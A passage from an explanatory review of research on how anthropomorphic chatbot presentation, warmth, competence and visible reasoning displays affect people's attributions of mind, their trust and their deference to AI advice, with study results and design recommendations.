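This result is fragile because it depends on the group in which the device described someone else's experience, and Jang and colleagues excluded 21 responses from that group that had arrived in a suspicious burst. The direct test of whether the picture changed the effect on human-likeness was also not significant. But most thinking panels have no human face, so the study gives designers a reason to be careful with deep confessions like this counsellor's, which are much stronger than a brief "That makes me sad."

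### Do people defer to a chatbot that seems to have a mind?

If seeing a mind in a chatbot made people more likely to defer to it, changing their beliefs about language models should change how often they defer. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with short videos in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In the first study, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched either one of three videos, each up to five minutes long, or no video. The videos presented language models as machines with internal mechanisms, as tools for particular tasks, or as companions with agency and intentions. They otherwise shared the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn.

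Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, a group that included intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
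| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. Some may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale.

Beliefs about language models can therefore shift within minutes. The displays in Cox and colleagues' experiment may have left these beliefs unchanged because a sentence such as "I aim to be supportive" doesn't describe what chatbots are.

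People who watched the companion video did not trust language models' outputs more, averaging 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.77 for people who watched the tool video. In a second study nine months later, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing responses from a fictitious model called Theta. The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but its viewers agreed with Theta about as often (76.6% of the time) as people who saw no video (75.8%).

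Using Theta may also have weakened the video's effect. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated the cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave lower ratings than those who did so before using Theta (5.41 versus 5.83). The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042).

#### Warmth and competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each hold 18 short exchanges with a chatbot that used Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 people, and its affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding them) for the other 57. Each trait had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and participants encountered all nine combinations of the two traits varied for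 their group.

The table shows how much ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 rose when each trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem human, while competence mainly made people trust it. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so a chatbot that is already fairly warm may gain little from a supportive thinking panel.

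The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret because instructing the chatbot to show more of it raised its perceived competence by 0.80 points but its perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31. People may have trusted this chatbot more because it seemed more capable.

Kadambi and colleagues also assigned each person a topic. Among the 58 people for whom the researchers varied warmth and competence, the chatbot scored 4.09 for human-likeness when the topic was relationships or a healthy lifestyle, and 3.32 when it was biology or history. Trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of topic. Someone with a personal problem may therefore see a chatbot as more human even before it displays any thinking.

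#### Intelligence and feelings

A third study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), connects beliefs about a chatbot's mind with the decision to take its advice. The participants, 410 US adults, judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and they could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control it. When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

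Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, which included reasoning and memory, and 12 for experience, which included fear and happiness. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher took its advice slightly less often.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they generally trusted its advice more (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow it (−0.10). A questionnaire about trust could therefore exaggerate how much seeing a mind in a chatbot affects people's decisions.

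These findings support the claim by Lack and colleagues that perceived competence drives deference. They give less support to the claim that people must first see the system as a thinker in a human sense, since seeing it as intelligent may be enough for them to defer to it. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, competence raised trust without making the chatbot seem more human, and Lack and colleagues note that people let calculators do their sums.

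None of these studies displayed a chatbot's reasoning, so it remains untested whether displayed reasoning makes people see a mind in the chatbot and, as a result, defer to it. Colombatto and colleagues did not randomise people's beliefs, so something else, such as general enthusiasm for AI, could explain why some people both rated ChatGPT as intelligent and took its advice. They also suggest that seeing a capacity for emotion in a chatbot might affect whether people take its advice more when the advice is about relationships or mental health than when the questions are about populations.

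### Should chatbots stop showing their reasons?

Lack and colleagues say in their abstract that people should be "actively discouraged" from asking models for reasons. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they recommend that designers limit visible reasoning in high-stakes settings until research shows that it is faithful, is useful and helps people reject wrong answers.

They suggest justifying AI advice the way doctors justify drugs. A doctor may not know exactly how a drug works, but can prescribe it because trials show that it helps certain patients. Similarly, tests of how often a chatbot's advice helps people would be a better reason to trust it than any explanation it displays. This argument is strong for medical diagnosis, where researchers can count errors. It is harder to apply to advice about a quarrel with a sister, because there is no agreed measure of good advice.

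The risk may also depend on who reads the reasons. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people who saw explanations were more inclined to follow AI advice uncritically. Experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice. Most people who bring personal problems to a chatbot have no training in psychology, although they know their own situation better than the chatbot does.

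There is some evidence that explanations help people reject wrong answers, although Lack and colleagues say there is none. Earlier research found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In the second video study, people agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its responses were consistent and 62% when they contradicted themselves. People could not have spotted the contradictions without the explanations. But the study does not show that they judged answers better, because Chen, Kim and colleagues put contradictions in correct and incorrect responses equally often.

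#### What users would lose

Some participants in the experiment by Cox and colleagues valued seeing the chatbot's thinking. One appreciated that it "did make its intentions clearer". Another said that reading the statement before the advice gave them time to gather their thoughts. The person who called it a "preface" felt more open with the chatbot.

But the participant who felt that the chatbot's intentions were clearer appreciated the text while mistaking it for the chatbot's "thought process in formulating the answer". The text had no part in producing the advice. Openness also carries a risk, as Kadambi and colleagues warn that people may tell a chatbot more if they consider it a friend, when they are in fact sharing the information with a company.

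Hiding the reasoning would also not stop people from seeing chatbots as intelligent. Participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 out of 100 in the summer of 2024, before reasoning displays became common. If people defer to a chatbot mainly because they believe it is capable, hiding its reasoning would leave much of that belief in place.

#### Keeping the reasons but changing the message

Another option is to let people correct the reasoning. Cox and colleagues cite research by Pang and colleagues (2025) in which people who could inspect and edit a model's reasoning while making decisions felt more in control and were more aware of the model's assumptions. Being able to edit the reasoning might encourage people to treat it as a draft rather than an expert's private thoughts, although the summary of that research does not cover whether it changed how human the model seemed.

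Designers could also explain what the chatbot is. Cox and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues that compared introducing a social chatbot as an intelligent entity, introducing it as a machine, and giving no introduction. People rated the chatbot more positively with either introduction than with none. Plainly describing a chatbot as a machine therefore doesn't necessarily make people like it less.

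Lack and colleagues recommend teaching people to be cautious about visible reasoning, and the results for the video that presented language models as machines offer some support for this. People who watched it agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent responses but only 57% of its self-contradictory ones, a significantly larger drop than in the group without a video. Since they still agreed with most of the consistent responses, a reminder that the chatbot is a machine may do little when its reasoning is consistent but wrong.
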